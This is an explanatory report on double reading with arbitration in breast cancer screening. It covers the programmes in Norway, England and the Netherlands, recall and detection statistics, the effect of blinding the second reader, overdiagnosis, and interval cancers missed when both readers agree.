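# Double reading with arbitration in breast cancer screening, and the replacement of one reader by AI

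## How does double reading with arbitration work?

Breast cancer screening programmes regularly invite women without symptoms to have an X-ray of the breasts, called a mammogram, so that doctors can treat a cancer while it is still small. England invites women from 50 up to the age of 71 every three years, and Norway invites women aged 50 to 69 every two years. In both countries, and in much of Europe, two trained readers each examine every mammogram and judge whether to recall the woman, which means inviting her back for further tests. This is called double reading. If the readers disagree, or in some places if either of them suspects something, a further expert review decides. Some programmes call this review arbitration when a third reader does it and consensus when a group does. This report uses arbitration for both.

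### From the X-ray to the result

*Self-reported symptoms among participants in a population-based screening program* describes how a radiographer in BreastScreen Norway, the national programme, first asks the woman about symptoms or recent changes in her breasts. The radiographer then takes two views of each breast, and the images go to one of 16 breast centres.

A radiologist compares the new mammograms with any earlier ones and gives each breast a score: 1 for normal, 2 for probably benign, 3 for intermediate suspicion, 4 for probably malignant, 5 for high suspicion of malignancy. A second radiologist independently does the same. In *How much radiologist time can be saved by implementing AI*, Hovda, Holen and Hofvind (2026) found a median of 25 seconds per reading and a mean of 41 seconds, after excluding readings of more than ten minutes as probable interruptions.

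*Screen-detected and interval breast cancer after concordant and discordant interpretations* (Martiniussen, Sagstad and colleagues, 2022) describes how the two radiologists' scores determine what happens next. If both radiologists score both breasts 1, the mammogram is a concordant negative. No other expert sees it, and the woman returns to routine screening. If one radiologist gives a 2 or higher and the other a 1, the case is discordant. If both give a 2 or higher, it is a concordant positive. Discordant and concordant positive cases both go to arbitration, where the two radiologists discuss the images and bring in a third if they cannot agree. A Norwegian radiologist who scores a breast 2 thinks it is probably harmless, so flagging a mammogram is a request for discussion, not yet a vote for recall.

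Arbitration ends in recall or dismissal. The programme treats a dismissed case as a negative screening, just like one that nobody flagged. *Risk of breast cancer after false-positive results in mammographic screening* reports that a recalled woman comes to a breast clinic one to two weeks after her screening for a clinical examination, more images, ultrasound and, if necessary, a biopsy. If the clinic finds no cancer, she goes back to routine screening.

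In 2024, Norwegian radiologists double read about 247,000 examinations. Hovda and colleagues report that 7.2% of these went to arbitration, 3.2% led to recall and 0.63% led to a cancer diagnosis. More than half of the arbitrated cases ended without recall, and roughly one in five recalled women had cancer.

### Who reads, and which cases go to arbitration

The English pathway is broadly the same. Under *Breast screening pathway requirements*, two qualified readers must judge every examination, and a woman without cancer and her family doctor should receive the result within two weeks. Some readers are specially trained radiographers rather than radiologists. The NHS guidance on image reading, *Breast screening* (2024), makes double reading mandatory but lets each local service choose its arbitration policy. A service may arbitrate when the readers disagree, when both report an abnormality,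 or when the woman has mentioned a symptom. It may use a single third reader or a small panel.

Those choices considerably change the volume of arbitration. In *Impact of using artificial intelligence as a second reader in breast screening*, Warren, Venton and colleagues (2026) used records from two London centres. One arbitrates only cases on which the readers disagree, and sent 3.9% of its women to arbitration. The other arbitrates every case that either reader proposes to recall, and sent 11.3%. Part of the gap arose because readers at the second centre flagged more healthy women before arbitration, which Warren and colleagues attribute to the difference in arbitration practice. Presumably readers flag more freely when they know a colleague will check every flag. When readers in the study arbitrated the cases again under each centre's own rule, the final recall rates were almost equal,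 at 4.3% and 4.1%.

*Breast screening* recommends that a lone arbiter, or the leader of a panel, also work in the assessment clinic, where recalled women have their tests, to learn which suspicious shadows turn out to be cancer. It also states that an arbiter can prevent unnecessary recalls but cannot find a cancer that both readers passed as normal, because that mammogram is not sent to arbitration.

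Double reading can be blinded, meaning that the second reader does not know what the first reader decided. NHS software offers blinding as an option, but paperwork that accompanies the images can reveal the first reader's decision. Blinding matters most at centres that arbitrate only discordant cases. If the second reader sees that the first has flagged a case and goes along with it, the case becomes a concordant positive and proceeds to recall without arbitration. *Optimising breast cancer screening reading* compared blinded with unblinded second reading and found signs that unblinded second readers copied some of the first readers' recalls, which bypassed arbitration and added false positives.

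Dutch practice has given more weight to a single dissenting reader. In the double reading studied in *Inter-observer variability in mammography screening* (Duijm and colleagues, 2009), the two radiologists discussed each discordant case, and the woman was to have further tests if either radiologist still wanted them. Other programmes have skipped the discussion and recalled every woman whom either reader flagged. Reader experience also varies. The 13 radiologists in *Impact of the second reader on screening outcome at blinded double reading*, who worked in a southern Dutch region, each read at least 10,000 mammograms a year. The English minimum is 5,000 cases a year, including both screening and symptomatic cases, and the median Norwegian radiologist in the study by Martiniussen and colleagues read about 3,000.

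Double reading of every mammogram is less common outside Europe. The Canadian Partnership Against Cancer's *Improving ACRs* describes double reading only the cases that a first reader would recall as the most realistic option given Canada's resources. According to the report, a second reading tends to reduce recalls when it covers suspicious mammograms and increase them when it covers normal ones.

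In the United States, one reader usually interprets each mammogram. Healio's *European breast cancer guidelines recommend screening every 2 to 3 years* (2019) quotes an editorial by the physicians Elmore and Lee, who put the American false-positive rate at two to three times that of some European countries. They mention single reading as one difference, but the health systems are also organised quite differently, so the comparison cannot show how much a second reader would narrow the gap.

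### The measures, on an invented example

In an example with invented figures, a programme screens 10,000 women. Both readers pass 9,300 of the mammograms, they disagree on 500, and both flag 200. All 700 mammograms flagged by at least one reader go to arbitration, which dismisses 300 and recalls 400. Further tests find cancer in 60 of the recalled women. Before the next screening is due, another 20 of the women screened are diagnosed with breast cancer, perhaps after feeling a lump. That makes 80 women with cancer and 9,920 without.

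The table shows the usual measures for this programme alongside the real values for 487,118 women in Norway. The Norwegian values are calculated from the counts that Martiniussen and colleagues published: 19,780 recalls, 3,024 screen-detected cancers (those diagnosed through a recall) and 911 interval cancers.

| Measure | What it means | Invented programme | Norway, 2006–2017 |
|---|---|---|---|
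| Recall rate | Share of screened women invited back for tests | 400 of 10,000, or 4.0% | 4.1% |
| Cancer detection rate | Screen-detected cancers per 1,000 women screened | 6.0 | 6.2 |
| Positive predictive value of recall | Share of recalled women who turn out to have cancer | 60 of 400, or 15% | 15% |
| Interval cancer rate | Cancers diagnosed after a screening that did not find them and before the next one was due, per 1,000 women screened | 2.0 | 1.9 |
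| Sensitivity | Share of the women with cancer whom screening found | 60 of 80, or 75% | 77% |
| Specificity | Share of the women without cancer whom the programme did not recall | 9,580 of 9,920, or 96.6% | 96.5% |

Sensitivity is the hardest of these to measure, because nobody knows how many cancers were present on the day of the X-ray. Researchers estimate that number from later diagnoses. But an interval cancer, one diagnosed between screenings, may have been obvious on the mammogram, barely visible, or may have grown afterwards. A three-year gap between screenings also allows more interval cancers than a two-year gap. Warren and colleagues followed women for 39 months and also counted the cancers found at the next scheduled screening. By that definition, two human readers with arbitration had a sensitivity of only 48%. The figure is low because every cancer that surfaced in those 39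 months counted as missed, not because the readers were exceptionally poor.

Overdiagnosis is the detection of a real cancer that would never have troubled the woman. It does not appear in the table because no one can observe it in an individual. NHS England's *Women attending first NHS mammogram hits 10-year high as thousands more cancers* (2026) lists it among the risks of screening, since some women will be treated for slow-growing cancers that might otherwise never have been found or done harm. If 6 of the 60 cancers in the invented programme are of this kind, they still raise its detection rate, positive predictive value and sensitivity. A higher cancer detection rate is therefore not automatically a benefit, and it helps to know what kinds of cancer the extra ones are.

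### Why false alarms weigh so heavily

Most screened women do not have breast cancer. Programmes typically find between 5 and 10 cancers per 1,000 women; NHS England reports 9.0 for 2024/25. At such a low prevalence even a very specific test produces more false alarms than cancers, as the formula for positive predictive value makes plain:

PPV = (sensitivity × prevalence) ÷ [(sensitivity × prevalence) + (1 − specificity) × (1 − prevalence)]

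In the invented programme, the prevalence is 0.8% and the formula gives the 15% in the table. If the same readers, with the same sensitivity and specificity, assessed a group of women of whom 10% had cancer, the figure would rise to about 71%.

Small changes in specificity have large effects for the same reason. If the invented programme lost one percentage point of specificity, it would recall 99 more women who have no cancer, whereas losing one point of sensitivity would mean missing less than one more cancer. A missed cancer is the more serious error because it can be fatal, but the number of extra recalls explains why programmes watch their recall rates so closely.

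In 2023–24, English services referred 68,664 women for further checks and found 16,677 cancers, according to NHS England's *Record breast screening level* (2025). The positive predictive value was about 24%, better than Norway's, but about 52,000 women had further checks that found no cancer. Recalls also take up clinic time, and Hovda and colleagues allow an hour of one radiologist's work for each, compared with well under a minute for a typical reading. However, *Breast screening* warns that services which recall fewer than 2% of women are more likely to have low cancer detection rates, and suggests that they examine their interval cancers.

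### Where the practice came from

Screening programmes adopted double reading because a second reader catches some cancers that the first misses. The Royal College of Radiologists' *Single Reader Hit and Miss Rates in the Breast Screening Service* records that double reading has been standard in Scotland since the screening programme began there in 1990. It later spread through the United Kingdom. The College estimates that double reading finds roughly 10% more cancers, but notes that without arbitration it also raises the recall rate. Programmes use arbitration to counter that increase.

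Double reading took time to spread. When Johnston and Brown costed changes to screening in England and Wales in *Two view mammography at incident screens* (1999), they had to allow for differences in reading policy between programmes. Double reading also requires twice as many readings, and there were too few radiologists to do them. According to PHE Screening's *New breast screening guidance enables radiographers to get involved in arbitration* (2016), training radiographers as readers gave the NHS the capacity.

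### The European recommendation

The European Commission's *European guidelines on breast cancer screening and diagnosis* (2019) suggest double reading, with arbitration for discordant readings, over single reading. The recommendation is conditional; the expert panel uses "suggests" for conditional recommendations and "recommends" for strong ones. The stated certainty of the evidence is moderate. A European Commission printout of July 2024 shows both ratings unchanged.

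The panel had several reasons for choosing the weaker verb. It estimated that double reading finds about one more cancer per 1,000 women, but its members disagreed about the size of this benefit. Ten called the desirable effects small, nine called them moderate, and one abstained. Fifteen of the 20 members voted that the balance of benefit and harm "probably" favours double reading, and only two voted that it favours double reading without that qualifier. Double reading would always cost more than single reading, by an amount that varies between countries.

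The age of the research was the main obstacle to a strong recommendation. Only one study used digital mammography; the others used X-ray film, which most European programmes have since abandoned. By the time digital equipment arrived, double reading was already routine in many places, and few programmes still had a single-reading group for comparison.

The same evidence does not show clearly whether double reading with arbitration changes the number of false positives. In the three studies that the European Commission pooled for test accuracy, it produced nearly the same number as single reading (46.1 and 47.0 per 1,000 women, respectively). In a partly overlapping set of four studies, double reading produced about 4 more per 1,000, but the margin of error includes no effect.

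## What do the second reader and the arbiter each add?

Screening software stores each reader's decision separately, so researchers can work out afterwards which women the first reader alone would have recalled, which the second reader added and which the arbiter decided not to recall. Taylor-Phillips, Jenkinson and colleagues (2018) did this in *Double Reading in Breast Cancer Screening*, using a year of routine records for 805,206 women from 33 English centres.

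First readers flagged 38,295 women (4.76%), and second readers flagged another 11,562. Recalling all of them would have meant a recall rate of 6.19%, but arbitration removed 16,994 women and lowered the rate to 4.08%. The centres found 7,055 cancers, and for 627 of them (8.9%) only the second reader had flagged the mammogram. On these figures, the second reader catches extra cancers but also adds many false alarms, and the arbiter removes enough recalls to bring the rate below that of the first reader alone.

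### What the second reader finds

The English method probably overstates the second reader's contribution a little, because it counts a cancer only if the woman went on to have tests. Suppose the first reader flagged a cancer, but the second saw nothing suspicious and the arbiter decided against recall. That cancer would go undiagnosed at that screening and be left out of the count, even though the first reader working alone would have recalled the woman.

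The Dutch study *Impact of the second reader on screening outcome at blinded double reading* avoids this problem because the programme recalled every woman whom either radiologist flagged, with no arbitration. In 99,013 screenings, first readers flagged 2,928 women, of whom 616 had cancer. Second readers flagged another 612, of whom 82 had cancer. This raised the recall rate from 3.0% to 3.6% and the cancer detection rate from 6.2 to 7.0 per 1,000. The gain of about 0.8 cancers per 1,000 women is almost the same as in England.

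False positives in the Dutch study rose from 23.4 to 28.7 per 1,000. Of the women in the second readers' extra recalls, 13% had cancer, compared with 21% of those the first readers recalled. The clinic resolved 69% of the extra recalls without a biopsy, using only imaging, compared with 59% of the first readers' recalls.

The Norwegian figures suggest that the second reader contributes around 12% of screen-detected cancers, close to the Dutch result (82 of 698), if both readers are equally skilled. *Screening-detected breast cancers* (2009) covered 1,033,870 screenings, of which 5.3% were discordant, meaning that only one of the two readers flagged them. Those discordant cases yielded 1,326 of the 5,611 screen-detected cancers, or 23.6%. Either reader could have flagged a given discordant cancer, so two equally skilled readers would each have flagged about half of the 1,326.

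The same study suggests that a single reader is more likely to overlook cancers that show up only as microcalcifications, which are tiny specks of calcium. These were the only visible sign in 25% of the cancers that just one reader flagged, compared with 18% of those that both flagged. The cancers found by the Dutch second readers showed a similar pattern, but the numbers were too small to rule out chance.

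In England, at least, second readers were better than first readers. *Optimising breast cancer screening reading* reports 9,656 screen-detected cancers among 1,119,191 women at 43 centres. Second readers had flagged 97% of these cancers and first readers 91%, even though second readers flagged slightly fewer women overall. Second readers who could not see the first reader's decision also did better, at 96% against 91%, so copying cannot explain the whole gap. The study suggests that more senior readers may tend to read second. If so, part of the apparent benefit of a second opinion comes from having a better reader. If those second readers had worked alone, adding the other reader would have found only 3% or 4% more of the cancers, compared with the 9% gained by adding a second reader to the first.

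These two English analyses both use data from CO-OPS, a trial that ran from 2012 to 2014 and tested whether the order in which readers see their cases affects their performance. Because the analyses overlap heavily, they should count as one body of evidence.

*Cost-Effectiveness of Double Reading versus Single Reading of Mammograms*, a smaller Spanish study, analysed 28,636 mammograms from a programme in Barcelona. According to the Dutch study, the Spanish team found no significant increase in cancer detection and concluded that double reading was not cost-effective. Across that team's two publications, detection was 4.2 to 4.8 per 1,000 with one reader and 4.6 to 5.2 with two. In a study of this size, a difference of 0.4 per 1,000 is about 11 cancers, so it is hard to distinguish a modest benefit from none. Costs also differ between countries. In the Netherlands a screening examination cost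 €66 in 2014, and less than a tenth of that paid for the screening radiologists, so dropping one reader would have saved little money.

None of these studies observed a programme that used single reading. Their "single reader" was always a first reader who knew that a colleague would look at the same mammogram. A reader working alone might flag more women, look longer, or do neither. Taylor-Phillips and colleagues and the Dutch team both acknowledge this limitation. The comparison is a sound account of what each reader found within a double-reading programme, but a weaker forecast of what would happen without the second reader.

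### What reaches the arbiter

The arbiter's cases are difficult because so few of them are cancers. Quinn, Jenkinson and colleagues (2026), in *Interobserver variability of recall decisions between mammography readers*, analysed CO-OPS data on the 401,682 women whose two readers could not see each other's decisions. They counted a woman as having cancer if she was diagnosed at that screening, at the next one, or between the two. The table adds together their results for first and later screenings.

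| Readers' decisions | Women | Women with cancer | Share with cancer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both flagged | 12,667 | 3,251 | 26% |
| Only the first reader flagged | 7,896 | 262 | 3.3% |
| Only the second reader flagged | 6,366 | 418 | 6.6% |

When both readers flagged a mammogram, about one woman in four had cancer, compared with about one in 21 when the readers disagreed. An arbiter who recalled every disputed case would send about 20 women without cancer for tests for each woman with it, while recalling none would miss 680 cancers in this group.

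Readers disagreed on 6.4% of women at their first screening but only 2.8% of women who had attended before. Quinn and colleagues attribute the difference to the earlier mammograms, which show whether a suspicious area is new. Disagreement was also more common when either reader had a high recall rate. Two such readers apparently flag different healthy women, so pairing them gives the arbiter extra work.

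### How arbiters decide

In *Independent Double Reading of Screening Mammograms in the Netherlands*, Duijm, Groenewoud and colleagues (2004) followed 65,779 women whose mammograms were read independently by two radiologists. The radiologists disagreed about 332 women, and still disagreed about 183 after discussing each case. A panel of three radiologists then looked at the mammograms of those 183 women and recalled a woman for tests if at least one member thought it necessary. The panel recalled 89 women, of whom 20 had cancer.

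Two years later, screening found cancer in three of the 94 dismissed women, at the spot the radiologists had disagreed about. Recalling all 183 would have raised the detection rate at repeat screenings only from 4.4 to 4.5 per 1,000, and the recall rate from 0.8% to 0.9%. The changes are small because this programme recalled very few women. Few programmes use such a permissive panel, and a majority vote would presumably have dismissed more women.

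Ireland uses larger meetings to arbitrate. AuntMinnieEurope's *Does double reading mammography make sense?* reports on a study by Nuala Healy and colleagues of 187,333 screenings at a Dublin centre between 2010 and 2014. Every two weeks, three to five radiologists, sometimes including the original readers, reviewed the cases on which the two readers disagreed. Radiology Business' *More proof that US radiologists must abandon the ‘single-reader paradigm’* gives the number of women discussed as 2,565. The radiologists recalled about 40% of them and found 108 cancers, 9.4% of all the cancers diagnosed.

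*Arbitration cancers* (Garnett, 2011), an audit of two screening rounds in Coventry, Solihull and Warwickshire in the English Midlands, found a smaller share. A third reader there decides discordant cases. The third readers recalled 27% of 5,635 cases and found 128 cancers, or 3.6% of the service's total.

| Setting | Cases in arbitration | Recalled | Cancers among those recalled | Later cancers among those dismissed |
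|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dutch panel (Duijm and colleagues) | 183 | 89 (49%) | 20 (22%) | 3 at the next screening |
| Dublin meetings (AuntMinnieEurope) | 2,565 | about 40% | 108 (about 10%) | 8 interval cancers, 12 at a later screening |
| Coventry third readers (Garnett) | 5,635 | 1,519 (27%) | 128 (8.4%) | not reported |
| Norwegian meetings (*Screening-detected breast cancers*) | 76,375 | 36,063 (47%) | 5,611 (16%) | 117 interval cancers |

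The rows can't be used to rank arbiters, because the arbiters saw different kinds of cases. Norway also discusses concordant positives, so its row includes them, and they contain most of the cancers. The Dutch panel saw only the cases that were left after the two radiologists had talked. A flag in the Dutch programme also meant a fairly strong suspicion, whereas a Norwegian flag can mean "probably benign". The share of cancers that depend on arbitration ranges from 3.6% in Coventry to 23.6% in Norway. That share reflects how often readers truly differ, but also how suspicious a case must be before they flag it and whether they can see each other's decisions.

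### The cancers that arbitration loses

The last column of the table is the least reliable. A woman whose suspicious finding is dismissed has no further tests, so a missed cancer is identified only if someone follows her for years and checks that the cancer arose in the suspicious area. Health Imaging reports eight interval cancers over five years at the Dublin centre, but AuntMinnieEurope notes that the centre documented its interval cancers poorly. The 12 later cancers were found among 1,285 women who returned for another screening, so the count excludes any cancers in women who did not return.

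In Norway, there were 117 interval cancers among 40,312 dismissed cases, a rate of 2.9 per 1,000. These made up 6.5% of all interval cancers in the study, which implies a rate of about 1.7 per 1,000 for all screenings. Dismissed women therefore had a higher risk than the average participant, as one would expect, since at least one reader had found their mammograms suspicious. Still, more than 99% of them had no cancer diagnosis before their next screening was due.

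The English data allow a rough upper estimate of how many cancers are missed because of arbitration. In the group that Quinn and colleagues studied, at least one reader flagged 3,931 women who had cancer by the study's definition, but screening diagnosed only 3,539 of them. The other 392, about 10%, were diagnosed later. Arbiters had decided against recalling some of these women, but others had tests that found no cancer, and some of the cancers found at the next screening round were probably new or in a different part of the breast. Arbitration was therefore presumably responsible for missing cancer in well under 10% of the 3,931 women.

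It is unclear whether a group misses fewer cancers than a single arbiter. *Review of the evidence on the use of arbitration or consensus* (Hackney, Szczepura and colleagues, 2017) collected 26 papers and found that some services prefer groups because they expect them to miss fewer cancers, but it found no evidence that they do. A dominant member can sway a meeting, and people may say what they think their colleagues want to hear. One research team avoided discussion so that no reader could overrule another.

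An older British comparison in the review even favoured a lone arbiter over a group decision. For small invasive cancers at repeat screenings, the ratio of cancers found to cancers expected was 1.18 with a third reader and 1.00 with a group decision. However, that study was 18 years old at the time of the review, so it dates from the era of film.

### Fewer recalls or more cancers

A programme that recalls everyone either reader flags finds the most cancers that two readers can find. Arbitration misses some of those cancers but produces fewer false alarms. Hackney and colleagues report that arbitration reduced recalls by 17.8% to 40.9% compared with recalling everyone either reader flags. The 2018 English result, a 34% reduction, is within that range. The highest figure warrants some caution because it comes from a four-month study of a single arbiter with more than 30 years of experience.

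The studies in the review found different effects on cancer detection, and many had weak follow-up. One Italian study had no follow-up data for 58% of the women whom the arbiter would have dismissed. Gaps this large can make an arbiter look more accurate than they are.

Dutch research by Klompenhouwer and colleagues, summarised in *Optimising breast cancer screening reading*, compared blinded with unblinded double reading in a region that recalled every case on which the two readers disagreed. The researchers then asked a third radiologist, chosen at random, to decide those cases retrospectively, and calculated what would have happened if the third radiologist's decisions had determined who was recalled.

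| Reading policy | Recall rate | Sensitivity |
|---|---|---|
| Blinded, recall on either reader's word | 3.3% | 83.1% |
| Blinded, with arbitration | 2.2% | 76% |
| Unblinded, recall on either reader's word | 2.9% | 75.5% |
| Unblinded, with arbitration | 2.3% | 72.7% |

Under blinded reading, arbitration would have cut recalls by a third and lowered sensitivity by about seven percentage points. Under unblinded reading, it would have prevented fewer recalls and lowered sensitivity by about three points. Blinded readers disagree more often, so more cancers are flagged by only one reader, and the arbiter has more opportunities to dismiss a cancer. However, blinded reading with arbitration was as sensitive as unblinded reading without it and recalled about a quarter fewer women.

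The arbiter's decisions in this exercise had no consequences for patients, and radiologists may judge differently when patients are affected. The Dutch baseline recall rate is also unusually low, at about 3%. Discordant cases are therefore likely to include fewer trivial findings, and dismissing a third of all recalls may lead to more missed cancers than it would elsewhere.

The number of extra recalls needed to find one more cancer varies considerably. In the Dutch study of 99,013 screenings, acting on the second reader's recommendations meant 7.5 extra recalls for each extra cancer. Recalling the 94 women whom the Dutch panel decided not to recall in 2004 would have meant about 31 recalls for each cancer found at the next screening. The panel was evidently good at identifying the women least likely to have cancer. ecancer's *Fewer recalls associated with higher rates of interval breast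 cancers* describes a large study that linked low recall rates with more cancers between screenings, which suggests that a programme can recall too few women. How many healthy women a programme should recall to find one more cancer is a question of values, and countries have answered it differently.

### Why it matters what the second reader knows

*Optimising breast cancer screening reading* measures how often English second readers copied the first reader's recalls. All 43 centres sent cases to arbitration when the two readers disagreed, and second readers worked without seeing the first reader's decision for about a third of the women.

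Seeing the first reader's decision influenced second readers only when the first reader had flagged the woman. Among women at their first screening whom the first reader had flagged, second readers who could see that decision flagged 74.7%, and blinded second readers flagged 69.8%. When the first reader had passed the mammogram, second readers flagged about 2.3% of women whether or not they knew this. Informed second readers thus turned some disagreements into agreements to recall, which can bypass arbitration.

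The differences after arbitration were in the same direction but small. The recall rate was 3.96% with blinding and 4.16% without it, so blinding meant about two fewer recalls per 1,000 women. The positive predictive value was 22.1% with blinding and 20.6% without it.

The study did not show clearly whether blinding affects cancer detection. Centres found 8.8 cancers per 1,000 women with blinding and 8.6 without. After adjustment for age, previous screening and differences between readers and centres, the odds of finding a cancer were 2.9% higher with blinding, but plausible values ranged from 3.0% lower to 8.9% higher. The estimated probability of a positive effect was about 83%. Sensitivity, based on interval cancers within three years, was nearly identical at 82.4% and 82.6%.

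Even the effect on recalls may have another cause. First readers have no earlier decision to copy, but they too flagged fewer women when the second reader was blinded (5.09% compared with 5.35%). They may have behaved differently because they knew whether the second reader would see their decision, or centres that use blinding may have more experienced readers or a different population. Restricting the analysis to the six centres that used both practices gave much the same result. This makes differences between centres a less likely explanation but does not rule them out, because readers were not assigned to blinding at random.

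In the Netherlands, blinding instead raised recalls, from 2.9% to 3.3%. The absence of arbitration explains only part of this. When a programme recalls every discordant case, a second reader who copies the first reader's recall doesn't change the outcome, because the woman would be recalled anyway. For recalls to rise, either blinded second readers must have flagged more mammograms that the first reader had passed, or first readers must have flagged more. English second readers showed no sign of being reassured by a colleague's pass. The results from both countries indicate that knowing the first decision matters, though perhaps in different ways.

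Scottish records suggest that seniority affects how often second readers agree with the first. de Vries, Staff and colleagues (2023), in *Service and clinical impacts of reader bias in breast cancer screening*, studied 83,265 examinations by 11 readers in north-east Scotland. Second readers there start out blinded but can choose to see the first reader's name and opinion. They agreed more often when the first reader was more experienced than they were, and less often when the first reader was less experienced. Deference is a plausible explanation, although the data did not show which second readers had looked.

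Pairs of readers who agreed more also sent fewer cases to the arbiter. The researchers measured agreement with Cohen's kappa, a score that is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for agreement no better than chance. A pair scoring 0.8 sent 36 fewer cases per 1,000 to arbitration than a pair scoring 0.4. Quinn and colleagues consider kappa unsuitable for screening because it is distorted when recalls are rare, so the exact size of this difference deserves little weight.

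De Vries and colleagues found no link between agreement and recall or cancer detection rates, but some pairs had read too few mammograms to show one, and the study had no data on interval cancers. They propose that newly qualified readers could start as unblinded second readers to learn. This may be good training, but it provides a less independent check.

### Are the extra cancers worth finding?

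The main objection to the second reader is that the cancers the first reader misses tend to be less advanced. In the English study of 2018, 30.5% of the cancers that only the second reader flagged were ductal carcinoma in situ (DCIS), in which abnormal cells are still confined to the milk ducts, compared with 22.0% of the cancers that first readers flagged. The invasive cancers that only the second reader flagged were also smaller, averaging 14.2 mm against 16.7 mm, and had spread to fewer lymph nodes. They tended to be of lower grade, meaning that the cells looked less abnormal under the microscope and were usually slower growing.

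If many of these extra cancers are overdiagnosed, part of the increase in detection led only to surgery and radiotherapy that did no good. Taylor-Phillips and colleagues raise this possibility, as does the Dutch study of 2018, in which 59% of the invasive cancers found by second readers were of the lowest grade, compared with 40% of those found by first readers.

However, small size alone is weak evidence of harm. A reader is more likely to overlook a small cancer than a large one, so the cancers left for the second reader will be smaller even if all of them are dangerous. Screening is also meant to find cancers before they grow and spread. A low grade is a better reason for concern, because grade is a better indicator than size of how a cancer is likely to behave.

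The cancers found by second readers differ moderately in grade from those found by first readers. Yee's *Does double reading improve breast cancer screening?* gives the full breakdown for England. When its percentages are combined, about 28% of the second readers' cancers were lowest-grade invasive cancers or low-grade DCIS, compared with about 21% of the first readers'. Highest-grade invasive cancers and high-grade DCIS together made up about 28% of the second readers' cancers and about 30% of the first readers'. The second reader therefore adds a somewhat larger proportion of slow-growing cancers and nearly the usual proportion of aggressive ones. In the Dutch study, too, the highest grade was about as common among the second readers' invasive cancers (9 of 61) as among the first readers'.

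Estimates of overdiagnosis across the whole English programme offer another check on how many of the second readers' extra cancers were overdiagnosed. Queen Mary University of London's *Benefits of NHS Breast Screening Programme outweigh the small risk of overdiagnosis* reports an estimate of 3.7% of screen-detected cancers, from a comparison of women who attended all their screenings with women who attended none. Applied to the 7,055 cancers in the 2018 study, that would be about 261 overdiagnosed cancers. Even if all of them were among the 627 that only the second reader flagged, which is very unlikely, more than half of those 627 would still have come to light in the woman's lifetime. But the university describes this estimate as considerably lower than earlier ones. If the true proportion were 10%, there would be about 706 overdiagnosed cancers, and the calculation could not rule out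 that all 627 were among them.

The most direct evidence that the extra cancers matter would be a fall in interval cancers. If a second reader finds cancers that would have surfaced within a few years, fewer should appear between screenings. In the Dutch comparison of blinded and unblinded reading, blinded reading, which gives a more independent second opinion, was followed by 1.5 interval cancers per 1,000 screenings, against 2.1 with unblinded reading. This hints that some of the extra cancers mattered, but both groups had two readers, so the comparison cannot show the effect of adding a second reader.

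A much larger English study was designed to answer that question. Health Research Authority's *Second film-readers and Test threshold relaxation in Breast Screening* describes a plan to measure how the programme's move from one reader to two, and past changes in its recall rates, affected interval cancers and overdiagnosis. The registry entry reproduced by Syfrah (2020) gives a target of about 13.1 million participants, drawn from women screened between 1988 and 2016, with follow-up of 13 years and in some cases up to 30.

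In this design, the extra cancers found at screening should be followed by a matching drop in later years if a second reader only brings diagnoses forward. If the total stays higher, the difference is overdiagnosis. The registry entry lists the study as complete in December 2024 but contains no results, and the analysis of breast cancer deaths depended on further funding.

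## Which cancers are missed when both readers agree?

A cancer that both readers pass is found only when the woman notices a symptom or a later screening detects it. Martiniussen and colleagues counted these cancers among 487,118 Norwegian women. They looked for interval cancers in the two years after the screening, and for next-round cancers, which are found at the next scheduled screening, in the 392,677 women they could follow that far.

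| Result of the reading | Women | Screen-detected cancers | Interval cancers | Interval cancers per 1,000 women | Next-round cancers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Concordant negative | about 437,100 | none | 735 (80.7%) | 1.7 | 1,650 |
| Dismissed | 30,242 | none | 117 (12.8%) | 3.9 | 277 |
| Recalled | 19,780 | 3,024 | 59 (6.5%) | 3.5 | 89 |
| All women | 487,118 | 3,024 | 911 | 1.9 | 2,016 |

The rates per 1,000 are calculated from the published counts. The rate for recalled women covers only the 16,756 in whom the clinic found no cancer.

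Four out of five interval cancers arose in women whose mammograms both readers had passed, yet these women had the lowest risk of the three groups. After adjustment for age and for whether it was the woman's first screening, dismissed women had 2.4 times the odds of an interval cancer, and women with a false-positive recall had 1.8 times the odds. The dismissed group still produced few of the cancers because it is so small: for every dismissed woman, there were more than 14 whose mammograms both readers had passed. (The 2009 Norwegian study also counted 117 interval cancers among dismissed cases, but this is a coincidence.)

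Martiniussen and colleagues suggest inviting dismissed women back after one year instead of two. Even if the extra screening found every interval cancer in that group, 87% of all interval cancers would remain.

The counts are of women, not spots on the image, so they slightly understate how many cancers both readers missed. A reader may have flagged a harmless shadow in one breast and missed a cancer in the other. Martiniussen and colleagues cite an earlier Norwegian review in which only 43% of the interval cancers that followed a false-positive recall were at the spot that had prompted the recall. In the rest, both readers presumably overlooked the cancer, if it was visible at all.

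### How advanced the cancers are

The next table gives the characteristics of the invasive cancers in the Norwegian study.

| Cancers | Median diameter | Spread to lymph nodes | Highest grade |
|---|---|---|---|
| Screen-detected, flagged by both readers | 14 mm | 23.6% | 23.9% |
| Screen-detected, flagged by one reader | 11 mm | 16.4% | 13.1% |
| Interval, passed by both readers | 19 mm | 39.9% | 41.4% |
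| Interval, dismissed | 20 mm | 42.1% | 49.5% |
| Interval, after a false-positive recall | 15 mm | 27.9% | 37.8% |
| Next-round, passed by both readers | 13 mm | 18.6% | 22.7% |

Interval cancers that both readers had passed were larger than screen-detected cancers and had spread to the lymph nodes much more often. Part of that difference would exist even if the readers never made a mistake, because fast-growing cancers are more likely to appear between screenings and are usually diagnosed only after a woman notices a symptom. The differences among the three groups of interval cancers may be due to chance.

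The cancers found at the next screening round were much like other screen-detected cancers, although both readers had judged the woman's mammogram normal two years earlier. They outnumbered the interval cancers by more than two to one. Many women with cancers that both readers had missed, or that had not yet developed, were therefore still diagnosed at a fairly early stage.

### Which of them could the readers have seen?

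Only some interval cancers are reading mistakes. To find out whether the readers could have seen a cancer, radiologists re-examine the screening mammogram at the place where the cancer later appeared. *Survival among women diagnosed with screen-detected or interval breast cancer* (Tsuruda, Hovda and colleagues, 2020) sets out the usual categories. A cancer is "missed", or a "false negative" in some studies, if the earlier mammogram shows an obvious abnormality at that spot. It has "minimal signs" if the abnormality is so slight or unspecific that nobody would expect a screening programme to recall the woman for it. It is "true" if the earlier mammogram shows nothing there, and "occult" if even the mammogram taken at diagnosis shows nothing.

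*True and missed interval cancer in organized mammographic screening* (2021) is the largest Norwegian review of interval cancers. Panels of five radiologists met at each of the country's 16 breast centres, with two members from that centre, two from another, and one who took part in every session. They could see the images taken at diagnosis and settled disagreements by majority vote. Hovda, Tsuruda and colleagues used the same method for cancers detected at the next screening round in *Radiological review of prior screening mammograms of screen-detected breast cancer* (2020).

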